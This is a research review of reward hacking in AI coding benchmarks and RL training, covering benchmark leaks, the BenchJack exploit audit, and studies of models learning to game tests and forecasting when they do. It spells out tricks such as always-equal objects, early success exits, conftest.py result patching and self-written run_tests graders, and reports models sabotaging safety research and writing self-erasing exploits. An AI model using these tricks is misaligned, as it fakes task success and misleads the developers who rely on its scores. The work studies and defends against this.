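### Patching an instance, a class or the design

A patch can close one hole, every hole of the same kind, or the route that makes such holes possible. Deleting one leftover folder or blocking one website closes only one hole. This can work well, but Poolside's agents went to other sites when they could not use GitHub.

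Fixing a whole class of leaks means closing every place where the same mistake can occur. For Git leaks, this means removing all later history from every task, not just the branch an agent happened to use. Before an agent starts work, Superconductor now keeps the history that leads to the task's starting point, so the agent can still study the project's past. It removes all other branches, tags and links to outside copies, clears Git's log of recent positions, and deletes any commits that nothing points to. The Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge*, a system for building training environments, removes later references as a routine step, so no one has to remember to do it for each repository.

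A benchmark designer can define a class of leaks narrowly or broadly. "Later commits in Git" leaves out build folders and installed packages, while "any copy of the answer that the agent can reach" includes them, along with the web. Zhang and colleagues found four forms of leak in this broader class. Even an installed program can reveal something about the answer. Cursor describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq in its container, but the container had been built after the bug was fixed.

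A design change removes the agent's access to whatever it could exploit. The usual example is keeping the verifier where the agent cannot change it. The agent submits its work, and a separate system checks it and records the score. This is straightforward when the work is a number or a file that the verifier can treat as data. It is harder with software, because testing a program means running it. CodeWorld applies the agent's changes in an isolated environment and discards anything else the agent altered on its own machine, but the submitted code still runs in that environment during the tests. Full separation would require running the submission in one process and judging its output in another that the submission cannot affect.

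### The Berkeley audit

All these repairs began after someone noticed an exploit, but a team at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for flaws before agents used them. In April 2026, the team reported on an exploit agent that it had tried on eight well-known benchmarks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). Without solving any of the tasks, the agent scored 100 percent on five benchmarks, roughly 100 percent on a sixth, about 98 percent on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73 percent on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use).

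The team's scanner, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, including every point where the scoring program handles something a tested model can influence. It then searches for known kinds of flaw, with help from conventional code-checking tools. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to affect as many tasks as possible. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary test. A high score therefore demonstrates a real flaw without relying on the scanner's analysis of the code.

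In their paper, Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. It achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten. They sorted the flaws into eight classes, which they had derived from earlier incidents:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
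| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution | The scoring program runs text or code supplied by the agent | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions to a language-model judge | None |
| Weak string matching | An answer scores by containing the expected words | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring program checks something easier than the task | MLE-Bench |
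| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring program accepts results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need | None |

The Git leak belongs to the second class, but the main flaw in SWE-bench Verified does not. The benchmark restores the official test files before scoring but keeps any other files the agent has created. A nine-line file can change the reported result of each test, so nearly every problem appears solved. Removing the later commits did not fix this. Finding the flaw took someone who was looking for ways to alter the score rather than find the answer.

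Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. One isolation failure can make every task exploitable, so it can matter more than a hundred mistakes in individual tasks, which may barely change the score.

### Repairs under renewed attack

Wang and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks could still be exploited after being patched. They gave a coding agent each successful exploit and the list of flaws, and had it repair the benchmark. The original exploit almost always stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable, although testing only the original exploit would have made them seem safe.

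Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on the four benchmarks that had responded best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patching, fewer than 10 percent of tasks were exploitable in each, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. They recommend redesigning the benchmarks outside this group, because patching the code cannot create a separation that the original design lacks.

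Their explanation is plausible, but the classes do not predict which benchmarks can be repaired. SWE-bench Pro had an isolation failure, as Terminal-Bench did, yet three rounds brought it below 10 percent. OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were both listed under trusting untrusted output, but only OSWorld was easy to repair. Ease of repair seems to depend on how much of the rest of the system already keeps the agent away from the scoring.

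The results also do not show that the repaired benchmarks still measure ability well. A patch can reject honest solutions, and a benchmark that failed every submission would be impossible to exploit. Comparing honest agents' scores before and after the repairs would help test this.

### What an audit can promise

Although a working exploit proves that a flaw exists, an auditor who finds none may have missed one. The Berkeley team's exploit agent scored 73 percent on OSWorld in April, but that was not an upper limit. In the team's May paper, BenchJack could exploit more than 90 percent of the same benchmark's tasks.

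If a benchmark has 20 flaws and an audit has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds them all is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Three independent audits would miss a given flaw only one time in a thousand, which raises the chance of finding all 20 to about 98 percent. But three rounds with BenchJack are not independent, because the same coding agent, Claude Code, drove both the attacks and the repairs, using the same list of flaw classes. If it does not recognise a kind of flaw in the first round, it may well miss it in the third. Using different models, human security experts and reviewers who have not seen the list would make the audits more independent.

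The list came from past incidents. Wang and colleagues checked that it covers all the cases they reviewed, but it may not cover exploits nobody has seen. Such an audit would probably have found the Git leak, because the programming knowledge needed is common. It is less suited to finding exploits like box surfing in hide-and-seek, which depended on an unfamiliar interaction between one simulator's rules.

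An audit also measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how often ordinary agents exploit them. BenchJack is told to find the highest score it can get without doing the tasks, while an ordinary agent is told to fix a bug. The audit found that nearly every problem in SWE-bench Verified was exploitable, but CAISI found successful cheating in well under 1 percent of its records.

The exploits that agents use most may also differ from those that score highest. On SWE-Bench Pro, BenchJack's main exploit relied on poor isolation and results that the agent could alter, but Claude Opus 4.8 Max mostly looked up the fix on the web. Repairing those flaws would not have stopped the lookups.

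Auditing a benchmark before use still has an advantage over reading records afterwards, because it does not require an agent to cheat first or leave evidence. Buntz recounts that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, unable to solve a task directly, wrote an exploit that erased itself. Wang and colleagues also turned their classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, which covers running a trial attack before release. Designers can use the checklist without running BenchJack. If SWE-bench's builders had asked whether the agent could reach the reference solution, they might have tested the code meant to hide it.

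## Coding models taught about exploits before reinforcement learning

Researchers can repair a benchmark to change which exploits an agent can use, or they can leave the loopholes open and change what the model knows before training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took the second approach in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using coding environments from the company's production training. They taught models three ways to pass tests without solving the problem, then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks where all three worked.

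One trick is to return an object that counts as equal to anything, much as GPT-5 did on the Django task in *ImpossibleBench*. Another is to end the program with a success code before the tests check anything. The last is to add a conftest.py file, which the testing tool pytest loads automatically, with code that changes every reported result to "passed".

MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied this knowledge in two ways. In one version, the prompt described the tricks. In the other, the prompt left them out, but the model had already read about them in synthetic documents, written by a language model to look like blog posts, news articles or research papers. They found that models that learned the tricks in training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research.

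*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) reports that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover exploits by exploration, without documents or a prompt. This is second-hand, but Yudelson and Ivanov thank two members of the Anthropic team for clarifying conversations, so it is probably well informed. Claude must have known how to end a Python program early, since this is elementary programming. It may have lacked the habit of connecting that knowledge with the tests.

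### An open replication

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes a replication at the UK's AI Security Institute. The replication used open models and competitive programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not solve in a single try. Half of the models came from the Olmo 3 family, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and half from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Every problem could be exploited with the same three tricks.

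| How the model learned of the tricks | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that described them and said not to use them | Learned to use them in most runs | Learned to use them in most runs |
| Synthetic documents only | Learned to use them in all four runs | Learned to use them in none of four runs |
| Documents and prompt together | Learned to use them | Learned to use them |

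The last row resulted from a configuration error. In the first row, rewarding the model for passing the tests led it to use the tricks even though the prompt forbade them. A separate comparison tested six prompts on the smaller Olmo model, which learned the tricks under all of them, soonest when the prompt encouraged exploits.

The models learned about the tricks from the roughly 70,000 documents. Afterwards, they mentioned one of the specific tricks in 25 to 30 percent of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent before. But when Golechha and colleagues gave them exploitable problems without describing the tricks, and before any reinforcement learning, the models almost never used the tricks, and the original models never did.

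Reward can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so training can reinforce an exploit that a model rarely tries but not one it never tries. Even so, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration in the runs that relied on documents, by letting the model make more attempts at each problem. If the model tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 8 attempts will include it 0.8 percent of the time, and a group of 64 will include it 6.2 percent of the time.

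They also raised a limit on how much one update can increase the probability of an action. As a rough illustration, if that probability could grow by at most 20 percent per update, going from 0.1 percent to 50 percent would take at least 35 updates. With a limit of 40 percent, it would take at least 19.

It is not clear why the GPT-OSS models did not learn to use the tricks in reinforcement learning, even though they had learned about them from the documents. They belong to a different family from the Olmo models, but they were also trained on the documents at a later stage. The Olmo models were trained on them straight after pretraining, before being trained to act as assistants, while the GPT-OSS models were trained on them after OpenAI had finished its own training.

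Inability does not explain why GPT-OSS 120B failed to learn some of the exploits it had read about in the replication. Yudelson and Ivanov trained it and another open model, Kimi K2.5, without telling them about any exploits, and both found their first ones fairly easily. The exploits they found included the early exit and the object that equals everything, both of which GPT-OSS had read about in the replication but not learned to use. GPT-OSS also replaced the command-line program with a dummy that always reports success. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments than the replication and arranged the training to encourage exploration, so these differences may have mattered more than whether the model had read about the exploits.

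The documents were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for GPT-OSS, but they can make learning faster. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The prompt always described the exploits. Without documents, some runs never learned to use the exploits. When the model had first been trained on about 56,000 documents on reward hacking, nearly every run was exploiting the tests after 10 to 15 reinforcement learning steps. Each step used four problems, so this took 40 to 60 problems, each attempted several times.

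These documents also presented reward hacking as acceptable, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. Jose and Stastny attribute the faster learning to both the facts and the favourable framing, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing documents that described the same exploits but condemned them would help separate the two.

The replications also differed on wider misbehaviour, which Jose and Stastny reproduced but Golechha and colleagues saw only in some tests and runs.

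### A few bad examples in Countdown-Code

A model can also learn exploits from examples of other models using them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle. The model gets a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and must combine them to reach a target, such as 57, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. In training, it earns reward if its edited test passes. An attempt counts as an exploit if that test passes but the answer does not solve the original puzzle.

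Many developers prepare a small model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the test so that any answer would pass, although nobody had asked it to cheat. Roughly 190 of the solutions they kept, or about 1.2 percent, were exploits.

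They then trained eight Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, two of the eight learned to exploit the test, and the rest got better at the puzzle. With fine-tuning first, all the models still began reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero, but for some the rate then rose rapidly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned the exploit without fine-tuning, ended up exploiting the test more than 96 percent of the time.

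Only some of the models learned to exploit, although Khalifa and colleagues write that the models did so within 100 steps (about 25,600 attempts if each step covered 32 problems with eight attempts each). In their results, Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. An exploit share of 1.2 percent was therefore enough for only some models.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's exploit rate stayed near zero, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the exploiting. The model also solved about 78 percent of the puzzles without exploits, more than under any of the other remedies they tried.

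The researchers varied the share of exploits by fine-tuning three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were exploits. Larger shares led to earlier exploitation. Llama 3.2 3B's exploitation rate eventually reached about 80 percent with all three sets, although it had stayed below 20 percent after the original fine-tuning. The 5 percent set contained only 100 exploits, about half as many as the original data, so the share of exploits seems to matter more than their number. The original data also gave the model far more practice at solving puzzles honestly, which may have reduced the advantage of cheating.

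Honest examples may have had this effect on another model too. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached an exploit rate of about 60 percent without fine-tuning, but what appears to be the same model levelled off at about 19 percent after fine-tuning on the 5 percent set. When a model finds the exploit by itself, the honest examples in a mostly honest set may lower its exploit rate more than the few bad examples raise it.

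The examples may also influence which exploit a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only by reinforcement learning, changed the puzzle instead. In one attempt, it could not reach the target of 57, wrote that the problem might contain an error, and gave 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175. It then changed the target to 175. The difference in model size could explain some of this contrast. Comparing the 3-billion-parameter model's exploits with and without the examples would test their influence more directly.

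The habit carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the share of exploits among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models mostly hard-coded the expected answers, which the puzzle had not taught them to do. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rather than a specific technique. Another language model identified the exploits, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of change.

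### Documents about a model's character

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, reported in January 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained pretrained models on documents about Claude's supposed behavior. One set of documents claimed that Claude always exploits its reward when it can, and the other claimed that it never does. Both sets used reward-hacking vocabulary about equally often, and neither taught exploit techniques or showed an exploit being carried out.

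The documents about a cheating Claude raised Claude Haiku's rate of reward hacking from 4.1 to 7.2 percent on tasks that gave the model an incentive to satisfy a request in a misleading way. The documents about an honest Claude lowered the rate from 4.1 to 2.9 percent. The pattern held for most of the other models in the study.

Hu and colleagues also gave Haiku Python problems along with the scoring code, which contained a flaw and comments explaining it. Haiku tried to overwrite the test in 0.09 percent of cases after training on documents about a cheating Claude, 0.02 percent without any documents and 0.01 percent after training on documents about an honest Claude. The prompt explained the flaw to all three versions, so the documents must have changed something other than knowledge of it.

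Realistic training as an assistant brought the rate of test overwriting back to about zero, but some influence may survive such training. In a further experiment, models went through ordinary fine-tuning as assistants and then simple reinforcement learning that rewarded exploits. All of them used exploits more, but those that had been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the others.

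### The djinn testbed

By contrast, the Qwen 3 models in *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, were slow to learn exploits even when given hints. EleutherAI built a testbed called djinn with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the solution is correct. Every problem description contains a hint about the flaw, written to look like part of a specification, a log or an error message.

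The exploits vary greatly in difficulty. In the list that EleutherAI later published, one of the easiest is to add a certain phrase to the code as a comment, which makes the verifier skip every test. A harder one is to use Python's debugging features to read the expected answer from the variables of the program that called the submission. A model might recall the debugging technique from pretraining, but it has to get the phrase from the hint because the phrase was invented.

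EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. In the run it illustrates, the measure of exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that rise came from honest but faulty programs that a weak verifier accepted, so the measure overstates the exploitation. The models learned exploits at a useful rate only when the prompt told them to look for some. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B did learn to overwrite tests, so the difficulty is not a fixed trait of the Qwen 3 family.

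EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each succeeded in about 35 percent of cases. When it did not, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 percent.

In most cases, fine-tuning made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. One of the few exceptions was an exploit that uses a standard Python testing library to replace the verifier's comparison functions. Both models managed it only after fine-tuning.

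In a follow-up, EleutherAI tracked how GPT-OSS 20B came to use exploit types outside its fine-tuning examples. The model produced 2 exploits in about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint, and its exploit rate was 61 percent at the last one measured. The more complicated types generally appeared later. Most of the write-up describes training and test exploits as separate, but one sentence says that training used the 611 test problems. If that sentence is right, the result does not show generalisation to new exploit types.

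The model seems at first to have written code that passed the flawed verifier by accident, and only later to have exploited the verifier deliberately. EleutherAI searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared for 62.5 percent of 56 exploits around training step 15, compared with 16.7 percent of 192 around step 44.

### Knowing, looking and using

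These experiments separate abilities that are easy to confuse. For a deliberate exploit, the chance that one attempt succeeds can be written as p = s × f × u, where s is the chance that the model looks for a loophole, f is the chance that it finds a workable exploit if it looks, and u is the chance that it uses what it finds. Knowledge of exploits mainly raises f.

In EleutherAI's test, asking for exploits should bring both s and u close to 1, so f was about 0.35 for both models. Without the request, s × u was about 0.25/0.35, or 0.71, for GPT-OSS 20B, and less than 0.14 for Qwen 3 32B. The models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS looked for and used them at least five times as readily. The test does not show whether s or u was lower for Qwen, because a request to find exploits also gives permission to use them.

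Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest that models often miss exploits because they search too little. Their trained models had learned a wide range of exploits, but in an unfamiliar environment they often tried only the first one they came up with. In one maze task, the file that computed the reward was on the disk and had a flaw. The models usually did not search hard enough to find the file, but they exploited the flaw on the few occasions when they did.

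A model can also have plenty of practice with an exploit and not use it. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the training prompt told models that they could override the test, and they did so in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed that sentence after training, exploits almost disappeared. The models still had the knowledge, but they had learned to apply it only when the prompt mentioned it. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining and found very different exploit rates, which also suggests that knowledge alone does not determine whether a model uses an exploit.

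The formula leaves out accidental exploits, such as the early ones in EleutherAI's follow-up. These may matter a great deal in training, because the reward is the same whether or not the model intended the exploit. A model that changes a target to 175 out of confusion receives the full reward, and training makes the same edit more likely.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show whether it was looking for an exploit. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model during training for drifting too far from the original model. With a larger penalty, the models more often reasoned about solving the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the exploit and no longer needed to reason about it. They varied the penalty in only a couple of directly comparable pairs of runs, and they do not claim that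 it caused the mismatch.

### Synthetic documents and the web

Golechha and colleagues argue that their set-up is plausible because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data, or may already be there. Every trick in these experiments uses ordinary Python features that programmers discuss in public. Yudelson and Ivanov's models rediscovered two of the tricks without special documents, so they had evidently learned the necessary programming from the web.

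Synthetic documents differ from web text mostly in how densely they cover a topic. The models in the UK replication trained on about 150 million tokens (word fragments) about the same few tricks, with no other text mixed in. Jose and Stastny used an equal mixture of synthetic documents and ordinary text. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several mixtures, including one in which only 1 percent of the documents described reward hacking, but even that is probably a far higher share than on the web. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their documents made the claims artificially prominent, partly because the model trained on them all together at the end of pretraining.

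Jose and Stastny note that synthetic documents contribute hundreds of millions of tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions. They found that their documents could teach a model a new association but could not undo one it already had. Web text may therefore shape a model's general attitude to cheating more deeply than synthetic documents do, even if it makes a particular trick less prominent in the model's answers.

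The synthetic documents also spell out how a language feature can be exploited. A Python manual explains how to redefine equality for legitimate purposes, and the reader has to infer that this could fool a test. A synthetic document on the same feature states that it passes tests without solving the problem. None of these studies compared equal amounts of the two kinds of text, which would show how much of the effect comes from knowing about the feature and how much from being told that it can fool tests.

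The exploits in Countdown-Code came from a widely used model that nobody had prompted to cheat, which is closer to ordinary practice. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's solutions could pick up similar exploits without noticing. Keeping only the solutions that pass the tests does not remove them, because successful exploits also pass.

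## A LeetCode loophole: forecasting when training finds it

Developers cannot always remove every loophole before training a model, and a full training run is an expensive way to learn whether the model will exploit one that remains. Several groups have tried to forecast when exploitation will become common during training. They worked mostly in coding environments whose loopholes they already knew, so they could count exploits from the first training step.

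### A grader that the model can replace

*Steering RL Training* (2025) introduced an environment based on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt tells the model that its solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but does not show that function or mention that the model could write one. If the model's code defines its own run_tests, Python uses that definition instead of the real one, so the model's own function grades its solution.

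The researchers left this loophole open on purpose. They think a developer could easily create it by mistake, by loading the tests and then running the model's code alongside them. They count an answer as an exploit if it passes the model's own version of run_tests but fails the full set of tests.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, with 256 answers per step (16 answers to each of 16 problems). Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run, exploits outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps, or 20,000 to 26,000 answers. The researchers then tested the trained models with other names for the grading function. The models exploited the loophole in 79 percent of answers, and in another 14 percent they solved the problem but still wrote their own grader. Some of these graders returned at once without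 testing anything, and others printed the results instead of checking them.

A model might write run_tests because it misreads the prompt as a request for tests. *Steering RL Training* rejects this explanation because the untrained model and a model trained without the loophole both hardly ever wrote it. This comparison shows that reward produced the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out confusion, because reward strengthens a confused attempt as much as a deliberate one. In a single run where the prompt explained how run_tests checks answers, the exploit rate after training was only about 21 percent, so confusion may have played some part.

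At a rate of 0.09 percent, the 256 answers in a step contain an average of 0.23 exploit attempts, successful or not. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^256, or about 21 percent, in the first step, 50 percent within three steps and 95 percent within 13. The model therefore probably tried the exploit early, and the exploit became common over most of the 80 to 100 steps. But failed attempts earn no extra reward. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the first rewarded exploit would take about 43 steps on average.

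The 0.09 percent figure is uncertain. The standard evaluation used 113 problems with ten answers each, so if the figure comes from there, it represents one answer out of 1,130. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.5 percent. At the bottom of that range, the first attempt would take about 170 steps on average, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that all the runs took off within about 100.

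### How GRPO makes a rare exploit common

GRPO reinforces or discourages each answer according to its advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Deng and colleagues, who studied the same loophole, gave a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the model's own tests.

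The size of this 3-point bonus cancels out of the advantage formula. If all 16 answers in a group compile and k of them earn the bonus, each of those k has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k), and their advantages sum to √(k(16 − k)).

| Rewarded answers out of 16 | Advantage of each rewarded answer | Advantage of each other answer | Total for the rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.9 |
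| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 0 | none left | 0 |

GRPO reinforces each success less as successes become more common, but the total reinforcement grows until half the answers succeed. An exploit therefore tends to spread slowly at first and fastest when about half the answers use it. Going from 0.09 percent of answers to between a quarter and a half takes eight or nine doublings, or about one every ten steps if the rise takes 80 to 100 steps.

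GRPO gives an exploit no more credit than a correct solution in the same group. The exploit's advantage is 3.87 if it is the only answer that passes, as may happen on a hard problem, but 1.48 if four correct solutions also pass. The exploit also works on every problem, while a solution to one LeetCode problem rarely solves another. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, reinforcing the exploit on one can make it more likely on the rest.

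### Initial frequency and onset

It seems natural to expect a more frequent exploit to take over sooner, and Deng and colleagues cite Jessica Li for this expectation. Li's experiments appear in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Li asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, a different one in each run.

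| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that were more common at the start took over sooner, though even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent of stories by step 100. Above about 1 percent, each doubling of the initial share made the takeover three to five steps earlier. The order of the rarest words is less certain. All six initial percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times.

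In Li's experiments, the scoring of the visible writing task mattered as well as frequency. In another set of runs, the rewarded word was always "silver" and the prompt stayed the same, but the scoring changed. When the model had to satisfy every instruction to score at all, "silver" reached half the responses after 38 steps. When it could earn partial credit on seven instructions, "silver" took 77 steps. In the first case, the visible reward was out of reach, so the secret bonus was almost the only thing training could improve. "Silver" also spread as the GRPO arithmetic predicts, and the secret reward varied most within groups when roughly half the responses contained the word.

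Deng and colleagues found that a higher exploit rate before training does not reliably make onset earlier, and Li's table is compatible with that. Li kept the model and task the same, and every use of the word earned the bonus. Deng and colleagues compared models with different initial policies and counted some failed attempts to replace the grader as exploits, so a model could start with a high exploit rate and earn little reward from it.

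Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, observed this in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, which could also rewrite run_tests. From the first step, both models tried to rewrite it in a large fraction of their answers, but they wrote real checks, which their own solutions failed. After about 10 steps, they turned to honest solutions, which rarely worked on medium and hard problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting run_tests, this time with print statements in place of the checks, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

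Wu and Tang then varied how often honest solutions earned reward. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to the exploit, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, still returned to it. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and the exploit returned sooner when the limit was tighter. Onset therefore depends on how often the exploit earns reward, which exposure measures, and on how much competition it faces from honest solutions.

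The order of the problems matters for the same reason. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orderings. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. The learning rate and the number of answers per problem also changed the onset. The onset varied even between runs with identical settings, because each run sampled different answers.

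### Simulating the training run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to forecast the range of likely onsets for a given recipe, meaning a starting model, an order of problems and a set of training settings. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes, of which 31 use the run_tests loophole. The other two reward answers that pass only the examples shown in the prompt.

SimHack does not run the language model. It tracks the probability of each kind of answer:

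1. For each problem, SimHack starts with the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. Deng and colleagues estimate these from answers that the model writes before training, 1,024 per problem for the run_tests loophole.
2. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws a group of answers for each. If the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79, a group of 16 will typically contain about three correct answers and no exploit.
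3. It weights each correct answer and each exploit by its GRPO advantage.
4. It uses the weighted answers to update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current step. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is Δ′ = (1 + ηm)Δ + ηb. Here Δ is how far training has shifted the log-odds of an answer type from their starting value, Δ′ is the shift after the step, and η is the learning rate. The weighted answers determine m, which amplifies or shrinks the existing shift, and b, which adds a new one.
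5. It repeats this to the end of training and records when exploits reach half of all answers. A hundred simulated runs give a distribution of onsets.

SimHack estimates from real training runs how strongly an exploit or a correct answer on one problem affects the others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with one recipe. They then used it to forecast the results of eight recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B, and ran each recipe ten times to check the forecasts.

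SimHack's forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. For comparison, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of the other five, and those predictions were off by 23.5 percent. Onset evidently varies so much by chance that five runs are too few to estimate the median accurately. The rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the recipes.

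One of the eight recipes has zero error under both methods. It used less than half the learning rate of the others, so most of its runs probably never reached onset. Deng and colleagues assign such runs the last training step, which makes a perfect match easy. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the five real runs, so SimHack is still more accurate.

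The ten small runs together used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities adds to this total. It requires 1,024 answers to each of the 992 problems, or about a million answers, as many as 17 average training runs produce, though generating answers takes less compute than training on them.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to simulate a collection of problem orderings and picked four hand-designed ones with promising forecasts. In real training, onset came 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four standard orderings. The models also gave 4.7 percent more correct answers before onset, in relative terms. The comparison does not include hand-designed orderings that SimHack ranked poorly, so part of the improvement may come from the hand design rather than SimHack's forecasts. Delaying onset also does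 not close the loophole, so a developer still has to stop training in time.

SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly an exploit on one spreads to others. The top-ranked problem asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, and its example answer hard-codes the results for three grid sizes and returns 0 for everything else. The third-ranked example joins reversed strings and looks more like a wrong program than a deliberate exploit. Training without the top-ranked problems would test whether they help the exploit spread.

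### Estimating rates too low to count

SimHack's starting probabilities are least reliable for the rarest exploits. If a model exploits a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,024 answers will contain no exploit nine times out of ten. When that happens, SimHack sets the starting probability to a small positive number instead of zero.

EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates without waiting for the exploits to appear, using importance sampling on its djinn coding problems. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit, let the model continue, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to start that way by itself. The estimate is the average of E × p(y)/q(y), where E is 1 if the model produces an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the model would write the opening y, and q(y) is the probability that the source of the openings would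 write it. If the model is 10,000 times less likely than the source to write an opening, each exploit that follows counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

The openings have to lead to exploits and also resemble what the model would write. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, GPT-OSS 20B, on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy produce reasoning. Five-word openings from this copy led to exploits 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for openings written by Claude. The original model was also much more likely to write the copy's openings than Claude's.

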